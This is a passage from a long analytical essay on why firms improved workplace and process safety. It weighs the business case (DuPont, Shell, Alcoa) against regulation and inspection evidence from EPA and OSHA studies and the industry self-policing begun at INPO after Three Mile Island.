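DuPont set up safety commissions in 1911 and a central safety division in 1915. Klein reports that deaths fell from 5.66 per million hours worked in 1910 to 0.09 in 1931, and that injuries fell by at least 90% between 1913 and 1931. Klein worked for DuPont, and the company's own programmes probably don't account for all of the improvement. DuPont was expanding from explosives into paints, dyes and plastics, which would have lowered its average death rate even if its gunpowder mills had become no safer. New workers' compensation laws were also making each injury more expensive.

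The clearest evidence that DuPont responded to losses is what it did after a 1965 accident at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, which killed 12 people, injured 61 and destroyed more than $50 million of property. Management then told every site to look for ways a catastrophe could happen there. Annual reviews followed, and in 1979 the company issued a comprehensive guideline on process hazards. Its stated purpose was to prevent serious incidents that might harm workers, neighbours or the environment, or cause "significant property loss or loss of business". So DuPont did come to treat disasters as a business risk, but it put the full system in place only after a disaster at one of its own plants.

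*Safety management systems from Three Mile Island to Piper Alpha* (Swuste, Groeneweg and colleagues, 2017) describes complaints from Dutch workers around 1980 about DuPont's approach to everyday injuries. The company had a procedure for almost everything, so any accident was bound to involve breaking one, which could affect a worker's pay and promotion. It also encouraged employees to follow its safety standards on holiday, arguing that accidents at home affected their performance at work. Staff said that DuPont bought them excellent protective equipment but would not consider redesigning the machines. Goggles cost less than a new machine, so a company that pursues safety to save money has an obvious reason to prefer them.

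### Shell borrows DuPont's method

By 1984 Shell had decided that it needed a more structured approach to safety, according to the company's own account in *Auditing Reduces Accidents by Eliminating Unsafe Practices* (Collinge, 1992). Shell noticed that at companies with good or fast-improving safety records, managers got visibly and personally involved and treated safety like any other business objective, such as production or cost control. In 1985 Shell turned this into a set of principles called Enhanced Safety Management. Hudson says there were eleven principles and that Shell drew on DuPont's experience.

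One of the main tools was the unsafe act audit. A manager picks a small area of a plant, stands back and watches people work for a few moments. He then talks with them about the hazards and how to do the job more safely, and praises what they already do well. He takes no notes while watching, because that would make people distrust him, and he normally doesn't discipline anyone. Afterwards he writes down what he saw and follows up on anything he promised to fix. Both supervisors and senior managers have to do these audits.

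Shell concentrated on behaviour because, by its own analysis, unsafe practices caused more than 80% of accidents that injured someone. That figure is suspiciously close to the 88% that Heinrich claimed in the 1930s. *What are we to make of safe behaviour programs?*, a paper from the Australian National University, argues that an unsafe act is only the last in a chain of causes and may not be the best one to address. If a technician climbs over a pipe because the walkway is in the wrong place, talking to him about it may stop him only briefly. Moving the walkway would work better but cost more.

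Shell's motives were mixed. Collinge wanted safety management to be a "cost-effective part of business management", which fits the business case. But Swuste and colleagues report that a senior manager in exploration and production found the number of deaths completely unacceptable and challenged a colleague to reduce it. This challenge led Shell to fund research by the Dutch psychologist Wagenaar and by James Reason, under the name Tripod.

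Tripod's conclusion differed from the audits'. Its researchers thought that most accidents were too complicated to blame on the person who made the last mistake, and they looked for the conditions that lead people to make mistakes. They listed eleven, including poor training, bad procedures and unclear communication, and ten of them had to do with ordinary business processes. If that is right, much of what prevents accidents is good management, which a company should want anyway, and this supports the business case better than a tally of dropped tiles does.

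### Hudson's injury figures

Hudson offers some evidence that the new methods worked. He plots lost-time injuries (those that keep someone off work) per million hours worked from 1985 to 1999, for Shell and for the oil and gas industry as a whole. Before 1985 Shell was no better than average. Its rate improved in 1986, which Hudson connects with Enhanced Safety Management, and the industry's improved after 1989, when he thinks safety management systems "began to bite". He calls the industry's overall improvement gradual but remarkable.

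He writes that the effect of management systems can be inferred from the figures but not proven. One difficulty is that the British regulations requiring such systems offshore took effect only in 1993, so either companies adopted them well before they had to or something else had already started the decline. Another is that Shell made up about 30% of the industry figure, so the two lines are not fully independent.

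The injury rate also depends on what counts as a lost-time injury. A worker who stays at home for a week with a broken finger has one. If his manager brings him in the next morning to sort spare parts, he is on restricted work and isn't counted, although the injury is the same. Hudson cites an analysis of one company in which a considerable part of the fall in its rate came from moving injuries into this category. He still thinks attitudes to safety changed a great deal over those years, and he may be right, but the injury rate alone isn't enough to show it.

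Deaths are much harder to reclassify. Shell's *Safety data* lists 20 deaths in 2009 and 2 in 2018, and the rate fell from 2.3 to 0.4 per 100 million hours. The improvement, at least in that later period, was more than a change in how incidents were recorded. Contractors accounted for 19 of the 20 deaths in 2009, so a company that counted only its own employees would have reported one death and looked much safer.

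### Alcoa and the forbidden calculation

Paul O'Neill became chief executive of Alcoa, the American aluminium company, in 1987. When his safety director told him that the company's injury rate was below the industry average, O'Neill replied that the only legitimate goal was zero. ISHN's *Treasury chief gets blunt about safety* (2001), a report of a speech he gave after leaving Alcoa, describes how he pursued that goal. He gave workers his home telephone number and told them to call if their managers didn't fix a hazard. Each of his 26 business unit heads had to phone him personally whenever someone in the unit lost a day's work to an injury. Managers had to fix a hazard the day they found it and couldn't leave the repair for next year's budget. O'Neill told a room of executives "We killed him" after an 18-year-old died while freeing a jammed machine in view of two supervisors.

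Alcoa's lost-workday cases fell from 1.86 per 100 workers in 1987 to 0.14 in early 2001. EHS Today's *NSC 2013* (2013) gives 0.23 for the end of his tenure, and reports that the company's market value rose from $3 billion in 1986 to $27.5 billion in 2000. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Workplace Safety Improves Performance*, David Michaels, a former head of OSHA, explains how safety and financial performance might be connected. To eliminate injuries, managers had to understand the manufacturing process and control it tightly, which also cut production costs and improved quality.

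Michaels's explanation is plausible, but the rise in market value is weak evidence for it. Share prices in general rose several-fold over the same period, and Alcoa also got much bigger. After O'Neill left, the company said it had 345 more locations and about 84,000 more employees than in 1992. The injury record is stronger evidence. The Boston Fed's *Accidents Will Happen* notes that American injury rates fell generally between 1992 and 2001, so the trend explains some of Alcoa's improvement, but Alcoa's lost-workday rate ended up at about a fifteenth of the average for American industry.

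Alcoa is an awkward example because O'Neill refused to make the business case. He told his finance staff that he would fire anyone who tried to calculate how much money safety saved, because he thought employees would stop believing in the effort if they saw it as a way to cut costs. He may have expected safety to pay anyway, and a manager can sincerely care about injuries while knowing that reducing them will help the company. But Alcoa kept working on safety well past the point where a company relying on a calculation like the one for the invented factory would stop. At least one investor thought O'Neill's focus on safety was bad for business. According to the blog Values-Driven Achievement, which retells a story from the writer Charles Duhigg, the investor left O'Neill's first speech to tell his clients that a "crazy hippie" was going to kill the company and that they should sell, which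 he later called the worst advice of his career.

So safety may have paid at Alcoa without the payoff being the reason anyone pursued it.

### What British managers said about costs

If cost drove the change, managers should know roughly what their accidents cost. Haefeli, Haslam and Haslam (2005), in *Perceptions of the cost implications of health and safety failures*, interviewed 283 managers, safety staff and workers' representatives at 129 British organisations, and found that most had no idea what accidents or work-related illness were costing. Only about a quarter of the organisations had ever tried to measure the cost of accidents, and none, as far as the interviewees knew, had tried to measure the cost of work-related illness.

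The researchers then got 40 organisations to record the costs of accidents as they happened, over periods of 4 to 16 weeks. The 795 accidents cost an average of £195 each, ranging from £3 to £20,859. These figures include only immediate costs, not later claims. The study was meant partly to find out whether seeing the costs changes behaviour, but most participants were unsurprised by the figures, and most did not start costing accidents or change how they costed them.

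When explaining why they worked on safety, people in these organisations mentioned liability claims, insurance premiums, legal exposure, reputation, customers' expectations, staff morale and moral duty. Accident costs as such were not the main reason. Haefeli and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 1,800 employers, in which only 10% said they would do more about work-related illness if shown evidence of the effect on their business.

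These interviews took place well after the changes of the 1980s, and people may prefer to tell a researcher that they act from duty. Claims and premiums are also costs, so the study doesn't refute the idea that companies act from self-interest. It does count against the idea that managers add up hidden losses and discover that safety is cheap, because the costs they noticed were mostly ones that a court or an insurer had brought to their attention.

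### A disaster that is cheaper to risk

The business case is much weaker for process safety. In another invented example, a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that would do $10 billion of harm. Its owner can pay at most $1 billion before going bankrupt. A new safety system would halve the chance of disaster and cost $2 million a year.

Without the system, the expected harm to society is one thousandth of $10 billion, or $10 million a year. Halving the chance is worth $5 million a year, so society would gain $3 million a year from the system. The company's own expected loss is one thousandth of $1 billion, or $1 million a year. Halving the chance is worth only $500,000 a year to the company, so it correctly calculates that buying the system would leave it $1.5 million a year worse off, and it turns the system down.

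In general, a company that looks only at its expected losses will buy a measure if

*cost < reduction in yearly chance × the most the company can lose*

whereas society should want it if

*cost < reduction in yearly chance × total harm*

In the example, any measure that halves the risk for between $500,000 and $5 million a year is worth its cost to society but not to the company. There was no such limit on what the company could pay for the twenty injuries, because no single injury could bankrupt it, though some of the cost fell on other people.

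The person who decides whether to buy the system may have even less reason to do so than the company. Hopkins (1999), in *For whom does safety pay?*, argues that it hardly matters whether safety pays in the abstract unless it pays for the relevant decision makers, and that too often it doesn't. He draws on the disasters at Zeebrugge, Bhopal and Piper Alpha and on an Australian mine. In the invented example, a manager who runs the plant for five years has about a 99.5% chance of leaving before any disaster, even without the new system. If he buys it, the $2 million comes out of his budget every year, and he can't point to a disaster-free record as evidence that it worked, because he would almost certainly have had the same record without it.

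In the preliminary discussions for the study by Haefeli and colleagues, most organisations were more concerned about the potential cost of a major accident than about the cost of frequent minor ones. That concern may lead a company to spend more on safety than the formula recommends. But it can fade after twenty years without a major accident, particularly if the injury rate is falling and people take this as proof that the plant is safe, as happened at BP's Texas City refinery before the 2005 explosion.

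### Reputation, insurance and social licence

Defenders of the business case can fairly reply that $1 billion is too low an estimate of what the company stands to lose. A company that survives a disaster may still lose customers, staff and permission to build new plants. It may also lose its social licence, the tolerance of neighbours, customers and the public that it needs to keep operating. Managers in some industries have cited social licence in interviews as a reason for going beyond compliance.

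In the example, halving the chance of disaster is worth $2 million a year to the company if a disaster would cost it $4 billion in all. The system therefore pays for itself if the owners also stand to lose future profits worth more than $3 billion. A large, profitable company that expects to be in business for decades could easily have that much to lose, but a small operator with one ageing plant probably doesn't.

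DuPont's response to the 1984 Bhopal leak fits the reply. The leak, which Klein says killed about 2,000 people, was of methyl isocyanate, which DuPont used to make an insecticide. Although the plant wasn't DuPont's, the company quickly developed a process that made methyl isocyanate inside the reactor from a less hazardous material and used it up immediately, so DuPont no longer had to ship or store it. In 1985 it issued new guidelines on risks to neighbours and on preparing communities for emergencies. A company thinking only about the damages it could be made to pay might have done less. But DuPont may also have been thinking about new regulation, because Bhopal had alarmed regulators as well as the public.

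Reputation works best as a reason to improve safety when outsiders can judge the results. ISHN's *The culture era cometh* (2008) links companies' interest in safety culture to the value of their brands. It reports that OSHA's Voluntary Protection Program, which recognises workplaces with good safety management, grew from 62 sites in 1988 to 1,970 in 2008, and attributes part of this growth to large companies that wanted to use their culture for branding. Customers can look up an injury rate, but they can't tell whether the yearly chance of an explosion is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. A company that cares about its image therefore has more reason to reduce injuries than to reduce the risk of an explosion.

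Insurance could in principle do better, since an insurer charges for the risk every year, before anything has happened. If the company insured itself for the $1 billion it can pay, a fair premium would be about $1 million a year. The new system would halve that, saving the same $500,000 a year that the company had already rejected as too small. Halving the risk would save it $5 million a year if it insured the full $10 billion, but it has little reason to buy that much cover voluntarily, because most of it would pay for harm that the company could otherwise leave to the victims.

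The insurer also has to notice that the risk has halved. It can judge the risk of cut hands from last year's claims, but a plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster will almost certainly have no disaster claims whether or not it installs the system. Unless the insurer sends engineers who can judge the difference, the plant pays the same premium with the system as without it. The company then has even less reason to spend the $2 million, because the insurer would pay for losses that the company would otherwise have to cover itself.

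## The view that law and inspection did the work

A regulator can send an engineer to assess the plant and make the owner pay for a missing safety system before an explosion, which the insurer in that example had little reason to do. *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan, 2005) says that most regulators and scholars of regulation think severe penalties, used fairly often, are crucial to getting companies to follow rules. If they are right, companies changed mainly because the law made them, and the savings and the talk about culture came later.

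### The arithmetic of getting caught

The simplest theory of deterrence treats a company as an "amoral calculator", which cares about a rule only because breaking it might cost money. Such a company complies if

*cost of complying < chance of getting caught × fine*

Suppose a small factory needs ventilation that costs $100,000 and lasts 20 years, which works out to $5,000 a year. An inspector comes about once in 50 years, and the fine for not having the ventilation is $7,000, so the expected penalty is $140 a year. The theory predicts that the owner won't buy the ventilation. At that rate of inspection, the fine would have to exceed $250,000 before buying it made sense.

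Real companies comply much more often than this. Thornton and colleagues cite research that found fairly high compliance even where the threat of punishment was remote. Still, in 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that about a quarter of the 6,600 facilities with the largest discharges had seriously broken their rules. Penalties like the one in the example would not explain why the other three-quarters had not.

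Companies may overestimate the risk. They may also fear something other than the fine, such as bad publicity, or feel obliged to obey the law. To find out, researchers have to separate specific deterrence, the effect on a company of being inspected and penalized itself, from general deterrence, the effect of penalties imposed on other companies.

### What companies knew about other companies' fines

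Thornton and colleagues tested general deterrence by picking eight penalties that the EPA had announced in 2000, each in a different industry or part of the country. In one case, an executive at a Denver electroplating company had let toxic metals run into the city's sewers despite 56 warnings over ten years. The researchers telephoned 233 firms in the same industries and areas and asked the person responsible for environmental compliance what they knew about such cases and what they had done in response.

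Only 42% of respondents recognised the case from their own industry. Although 89% could remember some company being fined, the median respondent recalled only eight fines in the whole country over the previous year or two, while Louisiana alone had fined 31 companies in a single year. Most of those who guessed the size of the fine in their industry's case guessed about a tenth of the actual amount.

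They did think that serious violators usually got caught; their median estimate of the chance was 70%. That is far above the one-in-50 chance in the example, but 70% of a $7,000 fine is only $4,900, so the factory owner would also have to expect a much larger fine to be deterred.

According to the theory, news of a penalty should make a company more afraid of getting caught, and that fear should make it act. The survey supports this only in part. About 63% of firms said they had done something after hearing of a penalty elsewhere, and firms that could describe particular cases were more likely to have acted. But firms that saw a higher risk of detection and a fine were no more likely to have acted.

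Thornton and colleagues suggest that news of a penalty mostly works as a reminder. For example, a manager who already means to comply might hear about a leaking tank at another company and check his own. The most common response was to review existing programmes, which 57% of firms had done, while 32% had put in new equipment.

The news also reassures companies that they aren't foolish to spend money on compliance while their competitors cheat. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, thought that 20% of people would obey any regulation, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would go along as long as the 5% got caught. The firms in the survey seemed to feel similarly, since 85% thought the penalty in their industry's case was reasonable, and most of the rest thought it too lenient.

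### Electroplaters and chemical companies

The same three researchers interviewed managers at 34 companies in Washington and Ohio, half of them electroplaters and half chemical companies (Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan 2004, *Motivating Management*). Electroplaters use baths of toxic chemicals to coat metal parts with another metal, such as chrome. Most of these firms were small, with a median of 32 employees. One manager remembered that 17 years earlier there had been two feet of sludge under the floor.

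Every electroplater questioned credited the industry's improvement to regulation or its enforcement. When asked how he had persuaded the owner to spend money on the environment, one manager replied, "Fear basically." About 60% of the electroplaters thought they had to comply or close down, and 35% could name a plating company that had gone out of business because of regulations or penalties.

Many of the companies saved money by changing, but usually only after the law had forced them to change. One company had been cooling its tanks with water that it then dumped in the sewer. It put in a cooling tower because it was told to, and its water bill fell from between $2,000 and $3,000 a month to $126. A man who ran a plating shop by himself saved chemicals by returning his rinse water to the process. When the interviewers asked whether he would have done this without the regulations, he said,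 "Probably not." Only three of the 17 electroplaters had looked for such savings on their own.

The water bill suggests that a company can overlook an obvious saving for years until an inspector makes it change something, which is a problem for the view that companies discovered for themselves that safety pays.

In other cases the law created the saving. A company that made coatings used to produce hundreds of tons of waste a year by washing out its tank each time it changed colour. It found a way to avoid the washing, which cut its waste to under 50 tons a year and its disposal costs from nearly $500,000 a year to less than $50,000. The manager said they did it because the company was liable for its waste "from cradle to grave". The company was acting in its own interest, but Congress and the EPA had changed what was in its interest. Without that liability and the rules on disposal, the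 waste would have cost much less to get rid of and the company would have had less reason to reduce it.

By contrast, most large chemical companies, those with more than 1,000 employees, said that fines had little effect on them. They treated the law as a baseline and went beyond it to manage risk and protect their social licence. One cut its methanol emissions further than the rules required because it used so much of it and the neighbours were worried. The manager of a plant three blocks from city hall said, "You look at the situation, you don't look at the law." He did not want to explain to a mother down the street why her child was sick, and his company shipped out all of its waste, although it could have argued that only part of it was hazardous.

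Gunningham and colleagues are sceptical of some of this. They noticed that some managers credited their company's ethos for steps that the law required, and they describe such companies as working in a "thick regulatory soup". A manager who has followed a rule for fifteen years may well stop thinking of it as a rule. The neighbours' views also depend partly on the law, because many people judge a company by whether it has violated a regulation. Permit hearings then give them a chance to act on that judgement.

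The interviewers also asked what would happen if enforcement stopped. Most electroplaters expected the industry to get worse but said their own company wouldn't. They would keep running the equipment they had, though labels and other "little things" might slip. One admitted that before writing a cheque for $80,000 or $90,000 he would look at what other companies were doing. Chemical companies mostly gave similar answers, and a manager at a large one thought upgrades would suffer. So the law may matter more for the next expensive purchase than for habits companies already have.

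Managers have reasons to sound law-abiding in an interview, and the EPA paid for the research. Many companies also declined to take part, although official records suggest that the electroplaters who agreed were about as compliant as other electroplaters.

These studies are about environmental rules, and pollution is easier to detect than many dangers at work, such as a careless shift handover. The man with the one-person plating shop said his was the only business in the county using those chemicals, so anyone who found them in the water would know where they came from. Gunningham and colleagues also wrote a version of the paper about workplace safety, in which they argue that the two subjects are closely connected in these industries. A toxic substance that threatens the neighbours also threatens the workers, and chemical companies often manage both risks through one system. That is a good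 reason to expect similar motives in both areas, but most of the questions were about the environment.

Social licence also seems to have little effect on companies that nobody notices. *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, 2009), a later study of diesel pollution from trucks, found that small trucking firms felt hardly any pressure of this kind. Their performance depended on what made economic sense in their part of the market. The researchers concluded that these firms were unlikely to improve much without strong direct regulation.

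### Implicit general deterrence

Many companies treat compliance as compulsory even though they know little about the fines other companies receive. Gunningham and colleagues explain this by implicit general deterrence, the belief, built up by years of inspection and enforcement, that violations will sooner or later be punished. A driver in an unfamiliar town slows down at a speed limit sign without asking how many tickets the local police wrote last month. Similarly, a plating company that learns of a new discharge limit starts working out how to meet it. The managers interviewed seldom weighed the odds of being punished, and most seemed to think they had no decision to make.

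The belief had some basis. Eight of the 17 electroplaters mentioned past violations, fines, jail sentences or threats of closure, and all of them had some kind of inspection at least once a year. The example of a factory inspected every 50 years therefore doesn't describe electroplaters well. These interviews show that frequent inspection can produce a habit of compliance, but they can't show how long the habit would last if inspections nearly stopped.

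This matters for Hudson's claim that regulation no longer drives the best companies. A company may feel no pressure from inspectors today because earlier inspections led it and its competitors to take the rules for granted. A government that cut inspections might see no change for several years and conclude that it had never needed them.

### The enforcement pyramid

Officials rarely prosecute. They handle most violations with warnings, requests to fix the problem and repeat visits, and save severe penalties for a few cases. In 1992, the regulation scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described this as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base and the harshest penalties at the top.

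Suppose an inspector finds unlabelled drums of acid at a small chemical plant. She explains the danger and asks the manager to label them. If the drums are still unlabelled a month later, she sends a formal warning. The next steps are an order with a deadline, a fine and, if nothing else works, prosecution or closure. Most managers label the drums after the first visit. Persuasion is inexpensive and doesn't antagonise a company that is willing to cooperate, but an unwilling company is more likely to comply if it knows that penalties will follow.

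The electroplaters seemed to want a system like this. Almost half preferred inspectors who gave them information and technical advice, yet many who supported the rules also wanted harsh punishment for companies that made no effort to comply.

The enforcement pyramid fails if inspectors never escalate to tougher sanctions. After twenty warnings, the Denver electroplater could reasonably have guessed that the twenty-first would do him no harm. British factory inspectors had a similar problem until they could issue the notices Robens proposed, which gave them an option between a friendly talk and a prosecution.

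### What one inspection does

Ordinary statistics can easily mislead about whether inspections prevent injuries. Inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an accident or a complaint, and these tend to be more dangerous than others, so inspections can seem to cause injuries. But a workplace that has had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, whether or not anyone inspects it, so inspections can also seem to prevent injuries even when they have no effect.

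California offered a way round this, because between 1996 and 2006 its safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that the agency could have chosen but didn't. The workplaces in each pair were in the same industry and region, and were as close as possible in number of employees.

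In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries than the comparison group, and that the cost of their injuries fell by 26%. The decline lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. The researchers found no sign that inspections put firms out of business or reduced employment or pay. The estimate for sales is much less precise, since the data fit anything from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%.

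The US Department of Labor, which includes OSHA, rated the evidence only "moderate". The state had picked firms for inspection at random, but the researchers didn't know which firms had been in the pool, so they had to build their own comparison group. That group might have included firms that the state picked but never inspected. The objection is fair, though the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections.

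Federal OSHA had also allocated some inspections at random. In a later study of these, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, again a fall of 9%. They calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing its targets better.

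Levine also estimated that each Californian inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. He could measure only about $33,000 of that, in lower workers' compensation costs. The rest comes from a survey in which business executives guessed how many dollars of indirect cost go with each dollar of direct cost. The estimate also doesn't subtract what employers spent on fixing hazards. Even so, these firms could have saved the $33,000 earlier, and most of them apparently needed an inspector to do it.

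The 9% fall may understate law's effect across whole industries, because the comparison firms lived under the same law and could expect an inspector too. The studies measure the effect of one more visit where inspections already happen, and Levine says his method can't measure how the threat of inspection affects everyone else. Implicit general deterrence would affect both groups, so it wouldn't show up in the difference between them.

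The dates are a bigger problem, because California's random inspections began in 1996, after most of the change they might help to explain. Levine lists several studies of OSHA's earlier years, published between 1979 and 1991, that found no effect of inspections on injuries, although a study published in 1993 did find one. None of these studies had random inspections to analyze. So there is good evidence that inspections prevent injuries now, but much weaker evidence that they did when companies started talking about safety culture.

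Totals for the whole period don't settle whether law and inspection made industry safer. Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections*, repeat a claim from the American trade union federation AFL-CIO that the 1970 Act has saved more than 712,000 lives. But they also point out that jobs have moved to less dangerous industries and that machines have taken over some of the work. And the American steel industry had cut its injuries long before a federal safety agency existed.

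### Visits with and without penalties

For *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement*, Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016) selected 43 studies from 11,947 references. They found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. The Institute for Work & Health in Canada, where Tompa works, adds that a company's first inspection improves compliance much more than later ones do. The chance of an inspection had less effect than an actual penalty.

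This finding may conflict less than it seems to with the pyramid, whose base consists of visits without penalties, because "penalty" has an unusually broad meaning here. OHS Canada, a trade magazine, reports that Tompa counted an order to fix a fault as a penalty, and that orders alone made workplaces safer. An inspector may therefore not need to fine anyone, but she does seem to need to give the company a written order, because the review found no evidence that purely advisory visits worked.

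The finding about the mere chance of an inspection may be only weak evidence against implicit general deterrence, because the studies behind it come from countries that had inspected workplaces for decades. If nearly every company already believes that violations get punished, a slightly higher chance of inspection won't change their behavior much.

Tompa and colleagues found moderate evidence that new safety laws have no effect on injuries either. The Institute quotes Tompa's warning against concluding that new laws are useless, since most of those studied made small additions to already strong systems. Bans on smoking at work clearly reduced exposure to smoke. Tompa thinks this may be partly because anyone can see whether a workplace is obeying a smoking ban. The old rules about fencing machinery were attractive for the same reason.

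Other reviewers are more cautious. Mischke and colleagues wrote *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries* for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. They concluded that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but not the short term. They thought the effect of fines was uncertain and the evidence was generally of low or very low quality.

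The newest review is more favourable. Schubert and colleagues combined studies from Europe and North America and found that inspected workplaces had a 25% lower risk of injury than others, with a plausible range of 3% to 43%. Inspected workplaces also seemed less likely to break safety rules, but this could be due to chance. Most studies of inspections didn't assign them at random, so the 9% figure from the Californian and federal studies is probably a better guide to the effect of an extra inspection.

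### Penalties that other companies hear about

In 2009 OSHA began issuing a press release whenever it fined a workplace at least $40,000. It sent the releases to local media and the industry's trade press, according to Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020). In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used the threshold as an experiment. A workplace fined $41,000 has probably behaved much like one fined $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. If workplaces near the first then improve more than those near the second, publicity is the most likely reason.

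Johnson found that after an OSHA press release, other facilities complied much better and had fewer injuries. Talking Biz News (2020) reports a 73% improvement in compliance. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release.

This effect is much stronger than the survey of 233 firms would suggest, perhaps because the news reached more of the relevant employers. Thornton and colleagues checked 40 EPA announcements and found that only ten got wide coverage, whereas OSHA aimed its releases at places where similar employers would read them. Managers can ignore a fine in another state more easily than one at a nearby factory.

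Johnson's evidence suggests that employers feared more than fines, and that they improved safety to avoid costly reactions from their own workers, who could presumably leave or ask for more money if they learned that the workplace was dangerous. The state finds violations and publicizes them in press releases, and workers supply much of the pressure to improve. The American Economic Association notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could make the press releases less effective.

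### Hidden injuries and ticked boxes

Critics of enforcement argue that punishing companies teaches them to hide problems. One electroplating owner told his workers, "If we get a fine your raise is gone". He meant to make them careful, but the threat also gives a worker who spills cyanide into a drain, and his workmates, a reason to keep quiet. INSAG had warned nuclear plants about this kind of discipline, and the reporting culture Reason described could hardly last under it.

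There is good evidence that companies hide injuries. In the late 1980s OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for keeping poor records. According to Levine, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled. The plants almost certainly had not become twice as dangerous, so they must have left out many injuries before. But these fines made the records more complete, because OSHA punished plants for failing to record injuries rather than for the injuries themselves.

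The risk is greater when an agency uses a company's own figures to decide whom to inspect. The University of Pennsylvania researchers, in work posted on the Center for Progressive Reform's website, argue that choosing targets by injury rate alone sends OSHA to many firms that follow the rules and misses firms whose low rates come from inaccurate reporting. Johnson and colleagues found that inspecting the workplaces where the most injuries are expected would prevent nearly as many injuries as the best method they tested. If companies knew of this policy, though, they would have another reason to underreport injuries.

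OSHA's Voluntary Protection Program, which relies on cooperation more than penalties, has the same weakness. A workplace needs an injury rate below its industry's average to join and stay in. Levine points out that members would therefore look safer than average even if the programme did nothing. If 100 average firms adopted its methods and the methods didn't work, some would still have fewer injuries two years later by luck, and only those could join. A firm could also qualify by not recording a few injuries, such as broken fingers.

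Concealed injuries don't easily explain the Californian result, because Levine and his colleagues used workers' compensation claims instead of the injury logs that inspectors look at. Some injured workers never file a claim, but an inspection gives neither them nor their employers a new reason to avoid one.

The interviews also give some support to the complaint about box-ticking. The manager of a small chemical company was proudest of having learned the regulations. Another manager thought most plating owners spent money on the environment to keep regulators away. Some fines also gave companies reason to worry about test dates. One electroplater complained of a $10,000 fine for testing new equipment late, when a competitor had paid only $1,000 for dumping waste.

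Still, injuries fell at the inspected firms in California, so the firms did more than paperwork, unless the paperwork itself made people safer. An inspection can prevent injuries even when a firm complies reluctantly, for example by getting it to put a guard on a press.

### Fining a plant before it explodes

None of these studies measured process safety. They counted injuries, claims and violations.

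In theory the law could help most with explosions, because self-interest does the least to prevent them. The company in the earlier example turned down a system that would have halved its plant's risk of disaster, because the system would have left it $1.5 million a year worse off. If an inspector came every year and always noticed the missing system, a fine of just over $1.5 million would make the system worth buying. With one inspection every 50 years, the fine would have to exceed $75 million. The company could pay either fine, but it could never pay for the full $10 billion of harm from a disaster.

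The difficulty with inspection is noticing the hazards. To see that a plant's emergency vents are too small for the reaction inside, an inspector has to understand the process nearly as well as the people who run it. Few governments employ many people with that knowledge, and most who have it work for the company or its competitors.

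## The view that companies policed one another because they shared one fate

On this view, companies in nuclear power and chemicals took safety more seriously because other companies in their industry, seeking to protect themselves, pressed them to. Engineers at a rival company usually know enough to judge whether a plant's emergency vents are too small, but ordinarily they have no reason to look, and the plant has no reason to let them in. That changes if an accident at one company would ruin the others as well.

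### One accident, twenty-one losers

The owner of the invented plant described earlier turned down a safety system costing $2 million a year, because halving the chance of disaster was worth only $500,000 a year to it. Suppose that 20 other companies run similar plants, and that after a disaster the government would close them all, costing each company $1 billion, as much as the owner could lose. Halving the chance is then worth $500,000 a year to each of the 20, or $10 million a year in total. They would come out well ahead by making the owner buy the system, or even by buying it themselves.

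But no single company would pay $2 million for something worth $500,000 to it. Each would rather let the other 19 send the inspectors, have the arguments and pay the bill, which economists call free riding. Each company also has its own plant, and would like the group to be strict only with the others.

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds two more problems. One is adverse selection, in which careless companies join the group to hide behind its good name. The other is moral hazard, in which a member improves less than it promised because nobody can see what it is doing.

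The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups should find it easier to overcome free riding. In a small group, one or two members may have so much at stake that they will pay more than their share. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) applies this theory to the chemical industry. A company as big as DuPont, for instance, might spend its own money improving the whole industry's reputation and still gain from it.

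### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency supply. In World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, Jim Ellis, who ran the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 2010, blamed human error, equipment and design. He said the accident had also exposed weaknesses in how the industry trained its staff, prepared for emergencies and learned from what happened at other plants.

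According to Claims Journal (2010), the accident halted nuclear development, so it also hurt utilities that had nothing to do with it. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission, and on its recommendation the utilities founded INPO in December 1979. Its first chief executive was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired vice-admiral and the first commander of the nuclear submarine *Nautilus*.

The utilities oversaw INPO but also gave it the authority to pressure any one of them. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, calls this step unusual and attributes it to the industry's recognition that what one utility does affects them all.

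### How INPO inspects a plant

INPO starts from written performance objectives, which the utilities helped to develop and have committed to meeting. A team of INPO staff and experts from other utilities then visits the plant. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, Oil & Gas Journal reported that an inspection took five to six weeks, and that INPO visited each of 66 sites, run by 26 utilities, every two years. By then some 13,000 people had taken part in these reviews, according to Ellis. They also took ideas home. For example, an engineer who saw a better way to track valve repairs at another plant could introduce it at her own.

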